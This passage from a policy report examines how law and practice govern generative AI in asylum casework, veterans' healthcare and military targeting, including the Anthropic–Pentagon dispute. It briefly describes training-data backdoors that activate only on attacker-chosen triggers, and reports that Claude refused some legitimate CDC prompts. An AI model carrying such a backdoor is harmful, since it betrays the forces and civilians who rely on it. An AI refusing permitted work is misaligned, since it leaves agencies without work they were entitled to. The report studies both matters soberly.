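| EU data protection law, Article 22 | A serious decision based solely on automated processing | In force since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A serious decision without meaningful human involvement | These provisions took effect in February 2026 |
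| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output that is a principal basis for a serious decision | Issued in April 2025, with safeguards due a year later |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | A weapon with autonomous functions | Reissued in January 2023 |

The AI Act excludes military uses, and the American memorandum excludes national security systems. The Pentagon directive is the only one of the five written to govern the use of force.

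### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 mostly places duties on the provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

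Article 14 does not require a person to check every output. Its strictest rule requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. That rule does not apply in policing, border control and asylum if the law considers it disproportionate. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since flawed advice misled even the physicians trained to use AI in the Pakistani trial.

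These duties were due to start in August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. A ministry that launches an asylum tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before Article 14 applies.

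The Act lists tools that help officials examine asylum claims as high-risk, but it exempts those that perform only a preparatory task, so a summariser may not have to comply with the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, give "neutral summaries" of asylum interviews as an example of such a task. The exemption covers a system that neither advises on next steps nor suggests an outcome. A system that recommends an outcome doesn't qualify, even if its provider promises that a person will check the recommendation.

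This distinction doesn't match how summaries go wrong. In the invented asylum case, a summary that recommended nothing still made a refusal more likely. Under the draft, a system loses the exemption if it introduces elements that the applicant never stated, which could disqualify a tool known to hallucinate. The draft has no matching condition for summaries that omit something, although the European Commission does set one for tools that only sort a case file. Providers also judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, based on what a system is intended to do, which is a poor guide to how often it fails.

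### Laws on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A token human signature doesn't exempt a decision from the article. European regulators' guidance from 2018 says that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data.

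The EU's Court of Justice extended the article to some recommendations in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when accepting or rejecting a customer. By the same reasoning, a tool that scored asylum claims might count as making decisions if officials nearly always followed it. A summary is harder to bring under this ruling, because it doesn't point to a particular outcome.

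Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act sets no minimum time for human involvement and doesn't say that the reviewer must read the original evidence, though ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

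Organisations may now take many solely automated decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond, and let them contest the result and get a human to intervene. The limits are tighter when a decision uses sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion or political opinions, and most asylum claims involve such data. But these rules apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A caseworker who reads a summary, thinks about it and refuses the claim is almost certainly meaningfully involved, even if the summary misled her.

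### The American rules

Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, applies to civilian federal agencies. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, health or safety. For such a system, an agency must test it before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight, offer a remedy or appeal, and consult users and the public. If the system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it or get a waiver from its own chief AI officer.

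The agency also decides whether a tool is high-impact. Officials can nearly always describe an AI summary as one input among several, and so not a *principal* basis for a decision. They have a reason to do so, because the memorandum also directs agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI.

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when they use weapons with autonomous functions. It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, but it requires realistic testing and operator training, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Software that recommends targets but fires nothing, such as Maven, largely falls outside these reviews because it isn't a weapon. Yet Bloomberg's sources said that staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations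 too much.

### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for veterans, gives staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA GPT alone had nearly 100,000 users in September 2025, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026) warned that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the tools' risks. The inspectors considered this urgent enough to publish before finishing their review.

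The VA Office of Inspector General published its full findings on 11 June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The department couldn't say how widely clinicians used the tools for patient care, so the inspectors looked at an internal app in which staff shared prompts. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes. These numbers show what staff used the tools for in practice, but they can't give a rate of use, because people who share prompts are probably keener than most.

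The department was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. It classed the scribe as high-impact and applied the safeguards in M-25-21. Those safeguards weren't required for the two chat tools, because the department didn't class them as high-impact, although a clinician can paste a transcript into either one and get much the same kind of note.

Department leaders told the VA Office of Inspector General that the chat tools were like search engines and that responsibility lay with the user. The office rejected the comparison, because a search engine finds existing pages and a chat tool writes new text. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". M-25-21 can be read that way, but it also calls for safeguards in proportion to the risk, and a false sentence in a patient's record seems equally risky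 whichever product wrote it. The department could have argued that a draft note isn't a principal basis for treatment, but the same argument would have applied to the scribe.

The department also couldn't trace errors. Patient records didn't show whether AI had helped write them. Staff file about 180,000 reports of mistakes and near misses a year in the patient safety system, and the inspectors found no mention of AI when they searched it. That doesn't show the tools were safe, because the form had no category for AI, and the AI lead at the department's National Center for Patient Safety said that a manager might file an incident under what happened to the patient without recording AI's role. The teams that launched the chat tools hadn't coordinated with the center, whose AI lead reported only one meeting about AI with the health service's digital office.

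The inspectors reported no error rate for either tool and no case of a patient harmed. To show what could go wrong, they cited the hallucination and omission rates that Asgari and colleagues measured on a different system. The inspectors found that safeguards were missing, which is a reason to look for harm but doesn't show that any occurred. They also used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and documents. They checked its output against the source material and judged that this use wasn't high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions.

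The department's Under Secretary for Health agreed to include AI risks in patient safety work and to consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools. He agreed only "in principle" to define which clinical uses are allowed. The target date for all three is April 2027. The promised guidance is to cover testing before use, monitoring, training and penalties for staff who misuse the tools. In the meantime, the National Center for Patient Safety got a seat on an AI committee and planned to add an AI category to the reporting system.

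In July 2026 the summary page of the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* still listed all three recommendations as open. *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) reported in September that the department wanted an organisation-wide contract for the scribe. The scribe, which has safeguards, is expanding gradually after pilots, whereas the general chat tools reached a very large number of staff first and will get clinical guidance later.

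The department's classification decisions will affect many more tools than these three. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes uses that range from patient care to benefits processing. The department had already told Congress's auditors that it struggled to follow federal AI policies, according to GAO's *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (2025).

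### A legal challenge to the British asylum tools

Britain has no general law on AI. In its *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, the government tells departments to keep "meaningful human control at the right stage". *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion from March 2026, assesses the Home Office's summariser and policy search tool against this standard. Open Rights Group, a campaign group, commissioned the opinion to help people challenge government AI, in court if necessary, so it presents one side's case rather than a court's finding.

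The lawyers' central argument is that a caseworker must consider all the material facts, and both tools select facts for her. If she relies on a summary that leaves out something relevant, her decision may be unlawful because she reached it by an irrational process or on a mistaken view of the facts. When the claimant fears torture, the assessment may also lack the rigour that the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The lawyers mostly describe these problems as risks, because whether they arise depends on how caseworkers use the tools.

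The lawyers are firmer about secrecy, which they consider likely to be unlawful. Claimants apparently aren't told that AI has summarised their interview and can't see the summary. This point also has the most practical value, because claimants could check their summaries without reading the transcript, though many would need a translation. The woman in the invented case would notice the missing clinic at once, because she knows what she said.

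According to the opinion, the Home Office had also published no assessment of the tools' effects on equality or data protection, had done only limited testing for bias, and had given no sign of considering alternatives without AI. The lawyers seem to be wrong in assuming that the policy search tool, like the summariser, gives no way to trace its text to a source, because the Home Office's evaluation describes the tool's references.

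The government says the tools make the process more efficient and that trained caseworkers make every decision. The lawyers had found no clear instruction for caseworkers to consider all the original evidence. Alex Norris, the minister at the time, later assured Parliament that caseworkers must do so. His assurance addresses the complaint about guidance but doesn't establish whether caseworkers follow the instruction, which matters because of the live tool's error rate.

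### Checks on military targets

People who approve targets suggested by software depend on the same safeguards as people who approve any other target. In May 2026, the Pentagon's internal watchdog published an evaluation of those safeguards (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026). The evaluation covers the department's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, not AI, and its fieldwork ended five months before the war with Iran.

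The plan had 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by the end of September 2025. The inspectors concluded that the department had not fully met any objective, though the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, says one was complete. Work progressed until February 2025, when officials proposed cutting back the programme. The defense secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as if he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, specialists left or moved to other jobs, and the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm.

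One objective of the plan was to reduce mistaken identification of targets and the biases that lead to it. The plan relied partly on red teams, which challenge the assumptions behind an operation, including whether a target is what the planners think it is. The Army reopened its red-team school in 2023 but later stopped funding the instructors. Joint Special Operations Command added cognitive-bias training to its mission rehearsals, but the inspectors found that the regional and other combatant commands still needed clear, standard training of this kind.

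There was also no common standard for how confident a commander must be to positively identify a target before a strike. The Joint Staff had standardised the terms intelligence staff use for their level of confidence, but only in doctrine, which is advisory. It objected that the plan never asked it to set a required level, and the action in question does refer only to terminology. Without a common standard, though, two commands could look at the same intelligence on the same building and disagree about whether it is good enough.

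The DoD Office of Inspector General asked for a plan to bring the department into line with federal law on civilian harm. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department already complied and didn't need a plan. The Inspector General's office disagreed and left its recommendations unresolved. Joint Staff and command officials had warned that losing the money and staff would raise the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. The cuts may also leave officers who review Maven's suggestions with fewer colleagues assigned to question them.

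### Who takes the blame?

The policy researcher Ben Green argues that rules on human oversight can do harm even when agencies obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as spotting a bad recommendation and overriding it. He also argued that oversight that doesn't work mainly makes a flawed system look acceptable, so agencies adopt tools they couldn't otherwise defend. When a tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact in a crash.

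Green's evidence came mostly from predictive scores. His first claim is too strong as a general rule, since the child protection workers in Pennsylvania tended to override faulty scores, but it holds up fairly well for generative AI, given how many planted errors doctors have missed. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows which tools agencies would have rejected if they couldn't have promised a human check.

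There are signs that blame is shifting to the staff who use the tools. Leaders at Veterans Affairs put the responsibility on users, and the department's planned guidance includes penalties for them, although it had given clinicians no error rate for the tools. Norris's assurance likewise relied on the caseworkers' duty to read everything. If a manager raises a caseworker's targets because the summariser saves time, the caseworker can either meet them or read as carefully as before. If she skims and wrongly refuses someone, the record will show that she broke the rule to read everything.

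The fault may lie in how governments write oversight rules, which could require proof that review works. Green proposes a similar requirement. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight is effective, and the public could examine and reject the case. Existing rules go partway toward this. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and M-25-21 requires testing before launch, but an agency could comply with either rule without testing its reviewers.

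*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a dilemma for regulators. Checklists are cheap but may not show whether oversight works, while experiments are expensive and depend on the setting. Testing the oversight of a single tool need not be prohibitively expensive, though. An agency could test its reviewers with planted errors, as airports do with screeners. If a team caught all of 30 planted errors, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate for similar errors at no more than about 10%. Real errors may be subtler, so the agency should base the planted ones on the tool's own past failures.

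Measuring how many errors reviewers catch would also change who is to blame for the ones they miss. If a ministry knows that its reviewers catch half of the errors and launches the tool anyway, it has chosen to let the other half through and can't plausibly hold a caseworker responsible for missing one.

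## What is the case for excluding generative AI from high-stakes roles?

The main argument for exclusion is that nobody can reliably predict when a language model will be wrong, or how badly. This matters most in war, where a mistake can kill and there may be no time to check. Better models haven't solved the problem, although some of the evidence for the argument is out of date and people are unpredictable too. Existing legal exclusions are narrower than campaigners want. They mostly keep AI from making the final decision but let it shape what the decision-maker sees.

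### An argument about weapons

*Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) makes the fullest version of the argument. Mary Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that generative AI should not control, direct, guide or govern any weapon until someone can model and predict its hallucinations.

She starts with the judgment that weapons require and describes four levels of reasoning for increasingly uncertain situations. A drone needs skill to stay balanced in the air, and rules to fly within a set area and take pictures. When no rule fits, it needs knowledge to form a new plan. In 2023 a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, its remote operators couldn't intervene in time, and the Air Force lost it.

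The highest level, expertise, is for decisions in which important facts may be unknowable. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed an Iraqi plant that had an English sign identifying it as a baby milk factory. American officials said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons, and people still argue about whether it was a legitimate target. Whoever decided to bomb it had to judge what the plant had produced, whether Iraq could have converted it, and whether the sign was a trick.

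Cummings argues that generative AI can imitate reasoning at the upper two levels but can't do it reliably. Hallucinations add false information to already uncertain situations. Giving a model documents to consult reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. In one study she cites, a model given documents still had a hallucination rate of 27.6% when summarising news. Researchers disagree about how to define and measure hallucinations, and no method reliably predicts when one will occur or how large the error will be.

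She doesn't think human supervision solves this. Operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and may start to follow the machine without question. She therefore considers generative AI unready for weapons even as an assistive tool, which would rule out a model that only suggests targets.

Cummings doesn't expect anyone to eliminate hallucinations, but she thinks researchers could learn which conditions make them likely. For example, if shadows in tunnels often made a self-driving car detect nonexistent objects, engineers could make its headlights brighter there. She doesn't give a figure for how accurately researchers must predict hallucinations, so a government that adopted her moratorium would have to choose one before it could decide when to end it.

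### What newer models have changed

Much of the evidence concerns GPT-4, which Cummings describes as the most recent model with many published studies of its reasoning. It planned successfully in about 12% of attempts without significant human help. It succeeded in 10.3% of route-planning tasks and averaged between 43.1% and 67.6% on complex eye diagnoses, far below trainee doctors. She also says generative AI struggles with mathematics.

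These results no longer describe the best models. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the study Microsoft published in October 2026, its diagnostic system far outscored general physicians on both typical emergency cases and very difficult ones. Models have also improved at visual tasks, but these remain a weak point. Misread images caused most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. None of this work repeats the exact tests Cummings cites, but her GPT-4 figures can't support a ban on models released in late 2026.

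The hallucination rates she reports for OpenAI's latest models are also a poor guide to ordinary use. The rates of 33% to 79% come from tests in which o3 and o4-mini answered factual questions from memory. When people used o3 in ChatGPT with web browsing, about one claim in eight was wrong, and the newer gpt-5-thinking was wrong less often.

She also writes, incorrectly, that neural networks produce a different output every time they run, even with the same input. Engineers at Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers from a language model once they fixed the order of its calculations. This mistaken premise barely weakens her conclusion, because a model that repeats its answers can still be wrong.

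Cummings's point about uncertainty has held up better than her numbers. In WARBENCH, the 2026 test of military planning, models produced much worse plans when they received contradictory reports, which are what she has in mind when she writes about the fog of war.

### Is a lower error rate enough?

A lower average error rate can matter more than predictable errors, though it doesn't make errors predictable. Suppose an intelligence unit has to classify 10,000 images, 3,000 of them taken at night. System A gets 500 wrong, all taken at night, while System B gets only 100 wrong, but in no pattern.

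Because the unit knows A's weakness, it can give the night images to human analysts. If the analysts get 6% wrong, 180 errors remain, which is still more than B's 100. If B had made 200 errors, A would have been the better choice. Predictability is valuable because it lets people take over the cases a system can't handle, and how much it helps depends on how many errors remain afterwards. Cummings's rule would allow A and bar B in both versions of the example.

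The example assumes that all errors are equally serious and that the images are a fixed set, which is less likely to be true in war. An average error rate doesn't measure how bad the worst error could be. An enemy can look for inputs that cause a model to make errors and then produce more of them. If a whole force uses the same model, the same mistake can occur in hundreds of places before anyone notices. A model's behaviour can also change in conditions the testers didn't try, as GPT-5.2's seemed to when it faced deadlines in simulated nuclear crises. A low error rate on past cases is therefore weaker evidence of reliability in war than in a clinic.

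Researchers can already predict some errors. In the hospital test by Zhang and colleagues, comparing repeated runs flagged nearly all the wrong diagnoses, though the method worked less well on harder cases. This is progress towards the condition Cummings sets, but few people would want to rely on the method for air strikes.

### Do people meet the same standard?

People's errors are hard to predict too, so a rule that disqualified decision-makers for unpredictable errors would bar everyone from being in charge of a weapon. People decided to bomb the Iraqi plant, and historians disagree about whether they were right. People also failed to correct the record of the school in Minab. Khan and Gopal's investigation in Iraq suggests that very roughly one coalition strike in ten was a mistake.

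Cummings could reply that human failures are more familiar. Armies know that tired and hurried officers make more mistakes, and they can shorten shifts or add staff. One officer's misjudgment also doesn't automatically spread to every other unit. These advantages are real, but they are differences of degree. It would be fairer to compare people and models on the same cases, measuring how often each is wrong and how well anyone can detect the errors. Nobody has published such a comparison for targeting.

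Without that comparison, the decision depends largely on who has the burden of proof. It seems reasonable to put that burden on the armed force that wants to use a new system, because the people the system might kill by mistake have no say in the decision. But a force that waits may lose soldiers, or kill civilians, through errors that a better system would have prevented.

Cummings uses self-driving cars to show what could go wrong. In March 2023 a car run by the company Cruise hit the back of a jointed bus in San Francisco. Its sensors had detected the bus, but its software had filtered out the rear section. Missed objects account for about 10% of crashes in federal data, and braking for objects that don't exist has caused about twice as many. These are shares of crashes, so they don't show whether the cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Albergotti also compares military AI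 to self-driving cars, but he does so to defend it, saying the cars have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. The cars depend largely on image recognition, so their record is weak evidence about language models either way.

### Extending the ban beyond weapons

Cummings applies her conclusion to every safety-critical system, which she defines as any system that can directly or indirectly injure or kill someone. This breadth is the least convincing part of her case, because it would cover the AI checker in Kenyan clinics, where physicians found fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool than in visits without it. The later trial was too small to rule out rare harm, but nobody had observed such harm, and a ban would have left the extra errors in place.

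Her premises also fit a clinic less well. A clinician usually has time to think, order another test, or ask the patient to come back. Patients seldom try to deceive the system, whereas enemies routinely do. Some medical decisions, such as whether to give an irreversible emergency treatment, do resemble weapons decisions, but they are a reason to exclude AI only from those tasks.

She considers the objection that restrictions hold back innovation, jobs and useful technology, but she takes more seriously the related objection that these systems can't mature without exposure to the real world. Nobody knew how common phantom braking was until the cars were on public roads, and she accepts that simulation alone probably can't make a generative system ready for use in weapons. In response, she proposes a national research programme on hallucinations, a new science of testing, and physical test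 ranges where developers can try rare situations under controlled conditions.

Test ranges would help, though their designers can't foresee every trick an enemy might use. An armed force can also get real experience by running a model alongside a live operation without letting anyone act on its output, as Gallifant and colleagues did with hospital notes. This makes the dilemma less severe than Cummings suggests, although someone would still have to find out what was really at each target.

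### Security, irreversible harm and accountability

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, and two colleagues argue that commercial models give enemies new ways to attack the military systems that use them. They also warn that personal data in these models could help hostile forces find people. They conclude that military AI may need to be kept separate from commercial models. Better accuracy wouldn't resolve these concerns. For example, a model could pass every ordinary test and still contain a fault, planted through its training data, that appears only in circumstances the attacker chose.

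Khlaaf also considers language models too inaccurate for targeting. No armed force has published an accuracy rate for a language model in that role, so any percentage has to come from another task or technology. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. That widely quoted figure is for image recognition, so it isn't evidence of how often Claude misreads an intelligence report.

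Irreversible harm is another reason for caution. An agency that wrongly excludes a safe tool can adopt it next year, but it can't bring back someone who was killed or undo the torture of someone it deported. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies because a hospital delayed adopting a better diagnostic tool. Irreversibility therefore favours exclusion only where waiting does less permanent harm than using the tool.

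Accountability is a different problem, because nobody can punish a language model. It can explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. An officer who approves its suggestion remains responsible, yet may have had no realistic chance of spotting an error in it. If AI were excluded, the person who made the judgment could at least be questioned about it, though there is no guarantee that this would happen. The mistake in Minab began with people, and the Pentagon still had not published its findings eight months later.

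### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which supplies generative AI models, tried to exclude them from a military role. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

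Anthropic bans the use of its models for autonomous warfare because it considers them too unreliable. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, its chief executive wrote that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which select and attack targets with no person involved (Amodei, 2026). He didn't oppose such weapons in principle, said they might prove critical to national defence, and offered to help make the systems more reliable. Anthropic later repeated that using current models in this way would endanger both soldiers and civilians.

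Amodei published no error rate to support this claim. It is somewhat more credible because a company has little commercial reason to call its own product unfit for a job, though Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution. The exclusion is much narrower than the one Cummings wants. It allows Claude to help suggest targets as long as people decide whether to attack them.

The Pentagon denied that it wanted weapons without human involvement. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it was asking only to use the model for all lawful purposes, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The department objected to a supplier setting limits beyond those in the law. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to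 the president and the department, not to a technology company. From outside government, Thayer (2026) argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will work when needed.

Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, argued that Anthropic could alter the model's behaviour during a war. He also said the company had told the department to call in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The government's lawyers cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The department's worry was legitimate,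 because a refusal at the wrong moment is a kind of failure.

The department also thinks that delay is more dangerous than imperfect AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. He described military AI as a race in which speed wins. If he is right, a cautious country could lose far more lives in a defeat than it saves by avoiding AI errors. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that his strategy measures success by how fast the department adopts technology, not by how well it works.

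Nobody has published figures that would settle this disagreement. Better testing could help, but Hegseth has included "test and evaluation" among the barriers he wants to remove, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. If the department tests less, it will find it harder to know whether it is moving too fast, though some testing rules may well be slow and pointless.

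Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept his terms. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use emergency powers to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products but gave the military up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The war with Iran had begun in the meantime, while Claude was still in use inside Maven.

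Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside the designation made under a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the two bans were purely contractual. The department could still choose another supplier.

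On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude under a broader law from 2018, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law doesn't require a bad motive. They reasoned that Anthropic may have no remote switch, but it shapes each new version through training, and the department can't use old versions for ever. Judge Henderson dissented from the 2–1 ruling because she thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage and didn't cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

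On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to do so. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

The courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier, so neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The dispute has also shown that one supplier's refusal can achieve little. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns. If they sell similar models without the restriction, the military will lose access to Claude but still use generative AI in autonomous weapons.

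### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

An international treaty could apply no matter which company supplies the software. In November 2026, a conference in Geneva tried to start negotiating one. It met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

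Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

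A binding treaty would still not have covered most of the military uses described so far. The talks concern weapons that can kill without human control, whatever kind of software they use, rather than language models that summarise intelligence for an officer who then approves a strike.

### Banning the tool or banning it from the final decision

American policy already sets a similar limit for nuclear weapons. A defence law passed in December 2024 says that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use them requires "positive human actions". This is a statement of policy, and it doesn't keep AI out of the systems that warn of an attack, so a president who makes the final decision in person could still receive a false warning.

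An Illinois law from August 2025 bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative work and, with safeguards, for tasks such as preparing records. AI may draft treatment plans if a licensed professional reviews and approves them.

| Exclusion | What AI may not do | What AI may still do |
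|---|---|---|
| American nuclear policy | Replace human action in carrying out a launch decision | Analyse signs of an attack |
| Illinois therapy law | Treat clients or make therapeutic decisions independently | Draft plans for a professional to approve |
| Anthropic's contract terms | Select and attack targets with no person involved | Help people choose targets |
| Cummings's proposal | Influence the control of any weapon, even as an assistant | Translate, brainstorm and do office work |

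Only the last of these would keep a model's errors away from the person who decides whether to use a weapon. The others depend on that person to catch the errors. In the hypothetical asylum case, a ban on automated decisions would have changed nothing, because a caseworker made the decision after the summary had already left out the clinic and invented the trip home.

Open Rights Group wants to ban AI from immigration decisions altogether, and the Home Office's assurance that people make every decision doesn't satisfy the group. The case for this ban is fairly strong. At least 15% of the AI summaries that specialists sampled were unfit for use, claimants apparently can't see what the tool wrote about them, and a wrong refusal can send someone back to torture. But caseworkers have a poor record without AI, and nobody has compared their own summaries with the tool's. A ban would remove the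 AI's errors but might not reduce the total number of wrong decisions.

A narrower ban could target wrongful refusals, the more dangerous mistake. The Home Office could let caseworkers use AI summaries but require a second official, who hasn't seen the summary, to read the full transcript before any refusal. AI would then not directly influence the second official's judgment. This rule would protect less against wrongful grants, and the extra reading would use up some of the time saved.

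An agency can't enforce any AI ban unless it knows which tools its staff use. The chief constable of West Midlands Police told MPs that his force hadn't used AI, then had to correct himself after learning that the nonexistent football match came from Copilot. General-purpose assistants now come with ordinary office software, so a ministry that excludes AI from asylum work would also have to stop caseworkers from pasting transcripts into a chat window.

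## What is the case for adopting it in stages under human review?

The main argument for staged adoption is that people already make many mistakes in these jobs, and an agency can't learn how staff will work with an AI system until some of them use it. Utah is testing this approach with a system that renews prescriptions. In the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, but the agreement governing the test doesn't specify how high that figure must be before doctors stop reviewing renewals before they are issued. Staged adoption suits routine, reversible decisions best. It works badly where one mistake could be catastrophic, and it fails if the agency drops its checks after the pilot.

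### People err, and so do queues

Excluding AI leaves people exposed to the errors of the existing process. Only about half of the British asylum decisions sampled in 2023–24 met the Home Office's own standard.

Delay can also do harm without anyone making a wrong decision, as when a patient runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment. Matt Pavelle, co-founder of Doctronic, the company behind the Utah system, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that Americans' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. He has a product to sell, and his 30% includes people who can't afford the drug, whom a faster renewal wouldn't help. But Utah does have a shortage of doctors. According to the company's proposal, all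 but five of the state's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county.

Supporters also argue that controlled use produces evidence. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) called the Utah pilot "sorely needed" because so little data exists on how AI performs in real settings. An agency that excludes a tool can still test it on old files, but it won't learn whether busy staff catch the tool's mistakes.

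The OECD argues in *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* that failures are inevitable and should happen early, in small trials, where losses are small and governments can learn from them. It also warns that without proper monitoring, governments may expand approaches already discredited in trials. Richard Sill of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, supports government AI for well-defined tasks, but wants adequate testing and oversight where it influences people's rights, benefits or safety (Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*).

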